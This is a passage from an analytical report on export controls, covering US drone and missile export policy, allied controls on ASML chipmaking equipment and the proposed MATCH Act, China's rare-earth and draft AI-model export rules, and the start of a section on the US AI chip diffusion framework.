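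The other members did not rewrite the regime's guidelines to match. The United States says it still supports the regime and considers proliferation when it reviews each sale. Some American commentators want to go much further. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for "more radical reform" and presents supplying allies with faster and more lethal American missiles as part of the solution. In July 2026 the Heritage Foundation (2026) urged Congress to loosen arms export rules and assert more American control over sales that fall under the regime.

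Vann Van Diepen, who used to lead American work on the regime, warned in February 2018 that easier rules for drones could legitimise easier rules for missiles with conventional warheads. A government that wants to sell such missiles can likewise argue that the regime is about weapons of mass destruction and that armies now use these missiles in ordinary wars. The CSIS proposal suggests he was right to worry, although the pressure has come from Washington itself.

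### Rival sellers or commercial cost?

One explanation for the failure is that rivals sold freely. By the time American diplomats circulated the declaration, China was already supplying partners that the United States had turned down, and it had no reason to sign. The evidence for this is good for sales that the United States refused. Jordan's purchase is a clear case of foreign availability, and the American limits mainly changed which country got the order.

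Competition from rival sellers explains much less about the conditions on use. A seller loses little business by asking buyers to promise to obey international law, and the 2016 signatories accepted roughly that principle. France, an American ally that has bought large American drones, did not sign. The drafting group consisted of friendly governments, yet it did not finish even a voluntary text, so Chinese competition cannot have been the whole reason.

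The other explanation is that the United States was unwilling to lose sales because of its own rule. American officials said openly in 2025 that they wanted to win back sales. In nuclear exports, by contrast, the United States kept its full-scope safeguards condition for 14 years while competitors sold reactors without it. It first loosened its drone rule in 2018, only about seven years after China emerged as a major armed-drone supplier.

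But waiting longer would probably not have worked. The nuclear condition already had other adopters when Congress passed it, whereas no major rival seller of armed drones had copied the American refusals by 2018. By then, the refusals had also lost the United States sales and weakened its military ties with partners for several years, with little benefit. Lost sales explain when Washington gave up better than why other sellers never followed.

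The two explanations also leave out how weak the original reason for the limit was. Few governments thought of the Reaper as a way to deliver a nuclear warhead. In reports from 2014 and 2018, RAND, an American research organisation, played down the danger of states converting drones into cruise missiles, and by 2020 American officials dismissed that danger for the slower models. American officials still believed in the purpose of the nuclear condition while they were losing sales over it, but they were losing sales of large drones to China because of a missile rule that they no longer thought should apply.

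## Chipmaking equipment: US rules and the response of allies

American export limits on large drones mostly sent buyers to China. Washington had a much better chance of getting other countries to adopt its rule on the machines that make advanced computer chips, because China was the buyer and almost every other important supplier was an American ally. Japan and the Netherlands wrote controls into their own law within a year, but by late 2026 the Dutch were refusing to go further on American terms, and Congress was debating whether to force them.

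### The rule of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. The equipment part worked mainly as a catch-all control. A company needed a licence to send anything under US jurisdiction, even a spare valve, to a Chinese plant that made any of these:

- logic chips, which do the computing, of the 14 or 16 nanometre generation or finer
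- DRAM memory chips of roughly the 18 nanometre generation or finer
- flash memory chips with 128 layers or more

By default, BIS refused a licence if the plant had a Chinese owner. American citizens and permanent residents also needed a licence to help such a plant, regardless of who had made its machines. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market in lithography machines, told its American staff to stop servicing Chinese customers.

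BIS justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced chips in weapons and surveillance. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The rule was therefore aimed at one rival, which made it harder for other countries to accept than the missile and nuclear controls.

The rule also needed allied support more than most. A lithography machine prints circuits by shining light through a pattern onto a silicon wafer. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which print the finest circuits. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan make the next best, immersion machines, which pass deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water to sharpen the image. Another Japanese company, Tokyo Electron, dominates the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals. American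 companies lead in several other steps, and one of them, Lam Research, expected the rule to cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023. If the allies did nothing, Chinese plants could keep buying lithography machines and replace some of the American equipment with Japanese models.

In 2022 the United States left foreign-made chipmaking machines out of its export rules and negotiated with its allies instead. It could have tried to claim jurisdiction over the machines immediately, since most of them contain American parts.

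### Japan and the Netherlands write their own rules

The Dutch government had already yielded to heavy American pressure in 2019, when it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It needed no new law to do so because EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list, but immersion machines and most of the other equipment that the United States now wanted to restrict were not.

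In late January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington but published no text. Japan announced its measure on March 31 and put it into force on July 23, 2023. It added 23 items to the Japanese control list: eleven kinds of machine for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. Exporters could use a simplified procedure for 42 friendly destinations but needed individual licences for the rest, including China. The Japanese trade minister said the measure was not aimed at any particular country.

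The Dutch rule took effect on September 1, 2023. It covered the more precise immersion machines, some deposition equipment, and equipment for the protective films that EUV machines use. The Dutch could act alone because EU law lets a member state control unlisted items on public security grounds. Their rule did not name China either.

The two governments went along for different reasons, and neither simply repeated the American ones. Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, said in January 2023 that her country would not adopt the American measures just because Washington had pressed for them. In March she gave parliament three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses, to avoid long-term strategic dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The first is close to the American reason. The third is an industrial policy aim that can equally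 support selling to China, since sales pay for ASML's research. Peter Wennink, who ran ASML until 2024, complained that ideology had replaced facts in the debate.

American pressure continued after the Netherlands and Japan adopted their controls. At the start of 2024 ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence to ship two advanced immersion lithography models to China, and Bloomberg reported that American officials had requested this. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Washington was threatening to apply its foreign direct product rule to allied companies that kept supplying China. The Dutch extended their controls to two older immersion models that September and to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Japan added four chip and quantum technologies to its control list in 2024. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*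 (Stan, 2026) describes the Netherlands as having mostly bent to American pressure.

The timing fits well with the view that the US coerced the Dutch, but the revoked licence also shows that the Dutch enforced their rule, at a cost to their largest technology company.

### One machine, three changes of law

ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion machine, is an example of how the rules work together. It uses 193-nanometre light, and its lens has a numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light it can focus) of 1.35.

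The Wassenaar list covers DUV machines able to print features of 45 nanometres or less. It estimates the smallest feature by multiplying the wavelength by a constant of 0.35 and dividing by the numerical aperture:

193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

On that formula every immersion machine falls just outside the list. Chipmakers had long since learned to print finer features than the constant implies. In October 2023 BIS lowered the constant to 0.25 in its own regulations, and the result became

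193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

which put all immersion machines inside the 45 nanometre limit.

A second measure, overlay, separates the newer machines from the older ones. Overlay is the error in lining up one layer of a chip with the next. The Dutch rule of 2023 covered machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, which excluded the NXT:1980i, at about 1.6. BIS set its limit at 2.4 and claimed jurisdiction over any such machine bound for an advanced Chinese plant if it contained any controlled American content, however little. ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego, so it could not easily avoid the American rule. For about ten months, a 1980i shipped from the Netherlands to China could need an American licence but no Dutch one. The American claim lapsed when the Netherlands put the machine on its own list in September 2024.

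On December 2, 2024, BIS issued a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. It covers foreign machines that contain a chip made with American technology, as nearly all modern machines do. But BIS exempted machines exported from 33 countries that it judged able to impose equivalent controls, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not exempt. A 1980i shipped to China from the Netherlands therefore needed a Dutch licence, while one resold from Malaysia needed an American one.

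| Period | Did ASML need a licence to ship an NXT:1980i from the Netherlands to an advanced Chinese plant? |
|---|---|
| Before November 2023 | No, though after October 2022 American staff could not help install it |
| November 2023 to September 2024 | Yes, from the United States |
| Since September 2024 | Yes, from the Netherlands |

The exemption was both an offer and a threat. Governments on the list kept control of their own licensing, and their companies dealt with one licensing office instead of two. These governments could also license differently from BIS, and American politicians soon objected to how they did so.

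### Controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

The allies would normally have proposed controls on all these items through the Wassenaar Arrangement. But after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia used the arrangement's consensus rule to block most new controls, so the other members had to agree on them elsewhere.

Several states had been working on common export control texts for quantum computers, equipment for inspecting advanced chips, and the technology for the newest type of transistor. They then put these into national law separately, Spain in 2023 and Britain, France, Canada and Germany in 2024. The wording was often nearly identical, but the coverage varied by country.

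The United States joined on September 6, 2024, with a rule that required a licence to send such items to almost any country. The same rule created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, which lets an American company ship an item without a licence to a country with an equivalent control on that item. BIS publishes a table showing which countries qualify for which items. A country that controls quantum computers but not chip inspection equipment gets the exception only for quantum computers.

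This reward is fairly small, since BIS would probably have approved most sales to these countries anyway. It is unlikely to have caused much of the adoption, because several countries had acted before BIS published the rule. It mainly keeps a plurilateral control from hampering trade among the countries that apply it. Unlike CoCom, the arrangement gives its members no veto over each other's sales, and they do not have to tell each other when they refuse a buyer.

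In September 2025 the European Commission updated the common EU control list to include items that some members of the multilateral export control regimes had kept off the regimes' lists. When the update took effect that November, quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment became subject to control in all 27 member states, including those that belong to no plurilateral group.

These listings are better evidence of a shared norm than the rules for lithography machines, which came from one government's campaign against one buyer. The listings apply to all destinations outside the group, several governments helped write them, and the United States was one of the later adopters.

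### Sales to China before and after

China's purchases from ASML rose steeply after the October 2022 rule and kept rising for a year after the Dutch rule took effect.

| Year | China's share of ASML's net sales | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | 26% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | Nearly a third | |
| 2026 | About 20% | |

The first three figures come from ASML's annual reports. The fourth comes from *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the last comes from *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report compiled from the foreign press.

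Part of the surge came from the controls. Chinese chipmakers had eleven months between the American rule and the Dutch one, and another year before the Dutch covered the older models, and they bought what they could. Another part was normal business. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs, and many of the machines went to plants making ordinary chips for cars and appliances. China's share later fell partly because demand for AI chips boomed outside China, so the fall does not prove that the controls eventually worked.

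The House of Representatives' select committee on China reported in October 2025 that the five largest chip toolmakers, three of them American, had sold Chinese customers $38 billion of equipment in 2024, two thirds more than in 2022. American companies could still supply Chinese plants that made older chips, so the gap between American and allied rules was only one reason why so much equipment reached China.

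Chinese companies' use of the machines is stronger evidence of a gap. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, well past BIS's 14 nanometre threshold. SMIC had no EUV machines, but Chinese engineers can get similar results from DUV machines by exposing each wafer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made this way. According to IO+, summarising the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese plants.

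Most of those purchases were apparently legal. That matters for the argument in Washington, because better enforcement of the existing Dutch and Japanese rules would not have stopped them.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. The Senate version, U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), works in steps:

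1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the machines and plants to cover.
2. They immediately begin talks with "allied supplier countries", meaning any friendly country that makes such machines.
3. Within 150 days, they certify for each country either that it has matching controls or that diplomacy has failed.
4. If diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department must apply American rules to that country's exports.

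The departments can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking concrete steps.

To match the bill, an ally would have to refuse licences for every covered machine going anywhere in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, except to existing plants with owners from other countries. Covered machines include all immersion DUV machines, and any others that China cannot yet make well and in large enough quantities to meet 75% of demand from the countries of concern. The ally would also have to refuse all supplies and servicing to a group of Chinese companies that includes SMIC and Huawei. Servicing covers remote help, training and software updates.

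If an ally did not match US controls, American jurisdiction would extend to any machine containing a trace of American content or a chip made with American technology. The Commerce Department could lift these rules once the ally adopted equivalent controls, and would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its own. BIS offered allies the same exchange in December 2024, but this version would set a deadline and give officials much less discretion.

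On April 22, Michael Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor, offered a softer substitute text with a longer deadline (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026)), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill the same day. In June he filed a similar version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)).

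| | Senate bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licence applications for covered machines | Refuse | Presume refusal |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both deadlines are short compared with the time Japan and the Netherlands took to bring their controls into force in 2023. Japan's controls took effect 289 days after the American rule, and the Dutch controls 329 days after it. Even after the January 2023 understanding, when the political decision had more or less been made, Japan took about 177 days and the Netherlands about 217. Neither would have met the Senate's 150-day deadline without the extension.

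### The sponsors' case

Supporters point first to the gap between American and allied rules. American companies may not sell even unlisted goods to an advanced Chinese plant or service its machines, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors face controls only on particular items. FDD Action's *H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware* (2026), an endorsement by a Washington advocacy group, describes the bill's purpose as closing this gap. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* adds that the present rules disadvantage American producers.

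Supporters of tighter controls also think immersion lithography is the best place left to apply pressure. Two companies in two allied countries make all the machines, each machine is the size of a bus and hard to smuggle, and China makes nothing comparable in volume. FDD Action calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". Servicing matters because a ban on new sales doesn't affect the 300 or so machines already in China, which need regular parts, adjustment and software.

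John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told *Het Financieele Dagblad* that ASML would eventually lose the sales anyway, because Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and push the company out of the market. The sponsors have some reason to want a deadline. The Dutch acted in 2019, 2023 and 2024, each time after American pressure, and Chinese buyers used the delays to stock up.

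In the Senate text, the sponsors present diplomacy as preferable to coercion, calling a diplomatic agreement with positive incentives "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". But the text does not specify or fund any incentives. It only requires officials to brief Congress on them.

### The objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. Its foreign ministry told POLITICO in November that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" because each country should set its own export rules. Ministers had made two trips to Washington by June, and *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated after the second. On November 26 Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that "we will not simply be told what to do". He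 said that if it passed, he would ask the American administration not to enforce it.

When EU trade ministers discussed the bill on November 30, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state media report based on POLITICO. Germany has a direct stake, since ASML buys its optics from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls were effective, with no leakage.

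Šefčovič and the sponsors are partly talking about different things. Leakage can mean machines reaching China in breach of European law, for which there is little public evidence, or lawful sales that help China make AI chips, for which there is a great deal. The disagreement is over whether those sales should be legal. Šefčovič offered deeper coordination with Washington but no particular change in the rules.

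Some objections concern cost, and estimates of the possible loss vary widely. IO+ puts the usual estimate of lost service revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, and total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion. 葉 cites a JPMorgan forecast that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. China is also likely to retaliate, perhaps by further limiting exports of raw materials.

Critics also doubt that the bill would slow China down. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Chinese plants cut off from maintenance might also take apart and copy the machines they have. The effect is real but hard to measure. China was already working on its own EUV machine after losing access to ASML's, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype, though it had not yet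 produced working chips. This supports Dassen's argument because a ban seems to have spurred the work, but it also supports Moolenaar's, since China would presumably try to replace foreign suppliers even if they kept selling. Neither side has shown how many years a DUV ban would delay China, and the case for the bill depends mostly on the length of that delay.

The American position is also inconsistent. The Trump administration has let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Dutch critics ask why ASML should give up selling the machines while an American company sells the chips. The House text gives them another reason for suspicion, because it forbids officials to use the waiver in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies.

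### Still undecided

The sponsors have tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Tech* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks' office posted on his website on July 15, reported that the Senate's main package of amendments would include the bill, along with two others on AI chips. Much of the technology industry opposed all three, and the administration had not publicly taken a side. The bill gained support in November after spying allegations involving Nvidia, although the allegations did not concern lithography machines.

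European lobbying intensified as the vote approached. On December 2, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten, appearing beside French President Emmanuel Macron, called the MATCH Act's chip restrictions "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026)). The Dutch parliament then warned American lawmakers in a letter that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect, and Jetten announced that he would appeal to Congress directly (The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026)). A senior European official said that the White House, when asked about the bill, described it as Congress's initiative.

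As of December 5, 2026, negotiators were still trying to fit the bill into the defence act before the year-end recess, and Congress had held no final vote. Press reports still gave the deadline as 150 days. If the bill passes in that form and the Dutch government rejects its controls, ASML would probably obey them anyway, because it cannot easily replace the light sources it gets from San Diego.

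## China's own export controls

China, the main target of the American chip rules, has never accepted the reason for them. Since 2020 it has built an export control system much like the American one, with control lists, licences and claims of jurisdiction over goods made abroad. It has used this system mostly to pressure other governments in trade and political disputes.

### A law on the American pattern

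China's Export Control Law of 2020 set up lists of controlled items and restricted buyers. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes the law as modelled heavily on the American system. One article allows China to take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests.

China started with raw materials. In July 2023, the month Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment took effect, it announced export licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It later added graphite, tungsten and tellurium. In December 2024, a day after BIS claimed jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking machines, China generally banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also banned all dual-use exports to American military users.

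Rare earths gave China more leverage. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply of these 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced very high tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of them to any country. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which go into the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles.

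According to CSIS, China stopped all rare-earth exports in mid-May, after the US Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States responded with is-informed letters restricting sales of chip-design software and of ethane, a raw material for plastics with no clear connection to national security. In June China agreed to issue rare-earth licences, and the United States agreed to lift its new controls and allow licensed sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. By then both governments were imposing controls so that they could lift them in exchange for concessions.

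### The October 2025 rules beside the American ones

On September 29, 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any firm in which they own at least a 50 percent stake. Ten days later China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued several announcements, including No. 61, in which it claimed control over certain rare-earth products made in other countries. The trade law expert Cui recounts both moves in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Most of the Chinese clauses have a close American counterpart.

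| Clause | United States | China, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign product with controlled content | Covered above 25% of its value for most destinations, 10% for embargoed countries, and any amount for a few products | Listed rare-earth products covered from 0.1% of their value |
| Foreign product made with the country's technology | Covered by eleven foreign direct product rules, most of them limited to certain destinations, uses or buyers | Covered if made with Chinese technology for mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling |
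| Shipment between two foreign countries | Needs a licence on much the same terms as an export | Needs a licence for listed Chinese rare earths |
| Companies owned by listed companies | Restricted from 50% ownership | Restricted from 50% ownership |
| Advanced chipmaking | Licence refused by default for Chinese-owned plants making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or finer | Case-by-case review if the goods are for logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer |
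| Help from citizens | Americans need a licence to help advanced Chinese plants | Chinese citizens need permission to help foreign rare-earth producers |

A Japanese factory selling $1,000 worth of listed magnets to a German carmaker would have needed a Chinese licence if the magnets contained $1 worth of controlled Chinese rare earths. Under the usual American threshold, the controlled content would have to exceed $250. The low Chinese threshold had an American precedent, because BIS had already set its own at zero for certain lithography machines.

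MOFCOM said it issued the rules because foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users. That is a common reason for export controls, and some of the clauses fit it, but the timing suggests that retaliation mattered at least as much. China probably learned the method by watching how American rules affected companies such as Huawei.

China suspended the clauses on foreign-made goods before they were due to apply on December 1, 2025, so it remains unclear whether Chinese officials could trace a dollar's worth of dysprosium through several foreign factories.

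### The truce and its extension

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended its 50% ownership rule for a year, and China suspended the October rules for the same period. China also suspended some older measures against the United States.

When the one-year suspensions were due to end in November 2026, the United States and China kept their rules suspended without dropping them. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) and several Chinese announcements postponed the decision on whether to reinstate them by about two months.

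| Suspended measure | Suspension now ends |
|---|---|
| US rule on companies half owned by listed companies | January 10, 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, battery technology and some other materials | January 10, 2027 |
| China's ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | January 27, 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities | Two months from November 10, 2026 |
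| China's trade and investment bans on 11 American entities | Two months from November 10, 2026 |

The extensions followed trade talks in New York and Washington in September. *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the two governments were still negotiating a lasting trade deal. *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (The News International, 2026) reported that the minerals extension came a week after another summit between Trump and Xi, who planned to meet again at the G20.

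The truce leaves many of China's export controls in force. Exporters still need licences for the seven rare earths that China listed in April 2025. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on dual-use exports to American military users also remains. CSIS found that nearly all new US export control actions affecting China had stopped after the 2025 summit. But BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips six days after extending its own suspension.

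The truce does not protect third countries either. In January 2026 China imposed export controls on Japan in a dispute that began with the Japanese prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell by 43% in the first two months, and rare-earth shipments by 78%, according to CSIS. Japan refines some of these materials for American factories, so the controls could eventually hurt American buyers as well.

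### Algorithms and AI models

China controls exports of know-how through a separate catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies, which it has revised several times since 2001. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies may not export prohibited technologies, while restricted ones go through a review. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok, China added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted category. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, then needed Beijing's permission to sell the app's algorithm.

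In July 2026 Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials were worried about the hacking abilities of American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export control catalogue. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft covers top-ranked models.

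The draft's most important distinction is between using a Chinese model and possessing one.

| How AI technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Online, through a website, an app or a direct connection to other software | Not an export |
| As a small version running on the user's own device | Not an export |
| Through weights or papers already published | Outside the controls |
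| As a new open-source release of restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| On a Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| As a restricted model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| As technology for AI that writes and alters malicious software | Prohibited |

The draft would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Most other AI technology would remain free to export.

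CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an official question-and-answer text on the draft, gives reasons similar to American ones. MOFCOM's spokesperson said that criminals or hostile groups could use such AI against critical infrastructure, that the controls would help keep AI under human control, and that they followed common international practice. The spokesperson also promised easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. The American licence exception for countries with matching controls is similar, but it depends on a country's own export law rather than on membership of an organisation.

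Safety concerns explain part of the draft, because a company can monitor online users and cut them off, but nobody can recall model weights from someone else's computer. By the same reasoning, open release would be the most dangerous route, yet the draft gives it an automatic licence. Commercial strategy explains that choice better, since free and cheap models have won Chinese companies many users abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Beijing is letting models flow abroad while making clear that it can stop them.

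The public could comment on the draft until November 15. In the meantime, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires companies to register before they transfer or license any listed technology abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers, had registered by October 22.

Beijing could also restrict models at home before export. Hogue-Spears notes in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that since 2023 many public chatbots have had to pass a government security assessment before launch. Providers had filed 346 services by April 2025. The assessments mostly concern content, but regulators could add tests of hacking ability without a new law. In April 2026 China also ordered Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents.

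### How far China has replaced American technology

American controls have made Beijing much more willing to pay for domestic substitutes. The 2025 restrictions on chip-design software lasted only a few weeks, but according to CSIS, China moved funding to its own software companies and still treated the work as urgent after Washington lifted them. In January 2026 Beijing told its customs agents to block imports of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, and told companies to buy it only if necessary. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as confirming in April that Nvidia had not sold any in China.

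Domestic chips are far from filling the gap. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are faster and its sales are growing. At that ratio, Huawei would need to make about 100 million chips in 2027 to reach half of Nvidia's computing power.

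The comparison overstates China's problem somewhat, since Nvidia supplies the whole world and Huawei mainly one country. Chinese chipmakers are also expanding quickly. China AI Dispatch's *The Exit* cites a *Financial Times* report that they aimed to triple their output of AI processors in a year. But faster expansion depends on chipmaking machines, and China still relies on foreign suppliers for the best ones. The MATCH Act targets that dependence.

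China has come closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. DeepSeek's V4 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on competitive coding tests in 2026, although DeepSeek acknowledged that the model trailed the leading closed models in general knowledge. Some of this progress came from more efficient training methods. It is limited evidence of progress in Chinese chips, because Chinese companies legally buy many advanced foreign chips and rent others through the cloud, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

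### Guardrails or bargaining chips

Some analysts think the US and China have reason to negotiate because each is vulnerable to the other. CSIS recommends talks on guardrails for export controls, such as standards for listing items and companies, checks on end users and limits on how far each country's rules reach abroad. MacCarthy (2026) makes a similar argument about AI models in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. He argues that each government fears the other's AI could help attack its networks, and that both would lose useful products if they banned each other's models. He proposes that independent auditors test all models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before release, under standards set by a neutral technical body.

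In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) had argued that American chip policy would prevent progress on international AI safety rules. The new channel suggests that this was too pessimistic, although an agreement to report incidents is much easier to reach than common rules on what companies may release.

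The evidence from the trade talks is less encouraging. CSIS argues that Washington weakened its case by trading away measures it had called essential to national security. Allies now have reason to wonder what shared controls are for, and whether they will bear the cost alone if Washington changes its mind. China has the same problem, because it has repeatedly imposed controls during disputes and relaxed them in return for concessions. In October 2026, days after publishing its draft, China protested against an American order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI. MacCarthy had warned in July that such bans would follow if the two sides did not agree on safety tests.

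Mutual vulnerability led China and the United States to negotiate over tariffs, minerals and chips in 2025, but they did not agree on which technologies are dangerous enough to control regardless of trade relations. China's proposed ban on exporting malicious-code technology might become such a control, since it would apply to every country and is not among the measures that the truce suspends. The main suspensions expire in January 2027. If China then offers to relax its model controls in exchange for chips, other governments will find its safety argument hard to believe. The United States would face the same doubts if it bargained with its own restrictions on models.

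## AI chips and cloud computing: US conditions on other countries

American controls on AI chips also affect friendly and neutral countries. A cloud company in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates that wants thousands of Nvidia chips may have to secure its buildings, screen its customers and report to the US government. Since January 2025 it has tried caps on chip exports to whole countries, then deals with particular governments, then a licence requirement that covers what a data centre does with its chips after delivery. Very few recipient countries have written these conditions into their own law.

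### How a chip licence sets conditions

BIS can make chip exports to a data centre in Malaysia conditional on guards, customer checks and regular reports, even though it has no authority over how a Malaysian company runs the site. If the company breaks its promises, BIS can refuse its next order or put it on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers. Data centre operators expand often and replace their chips every few years, so a refusal hurts them long after the first delivery.

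Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, but a foreign direct product rule gives the US jurisdiction over them everywhere. Buyers also have few alternatives, since Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) describes it as a framework for regulating the worldwide spread of AI models and large clusters of chips. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, buyers and countries would get the most advanced American technology if they accepted certain safety and security measures. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted Alan Estevez, its head at the time, as saying the rule would ensure "the responsible diffusion of frontier AI technology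 across the world".

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, then exempted some buyers. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

| Group | Members | Access to chips |
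|---|---|---|
| Favoured allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | Almost unlimited for companies based there |
| Middle tier | Most other countries | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a national cap |
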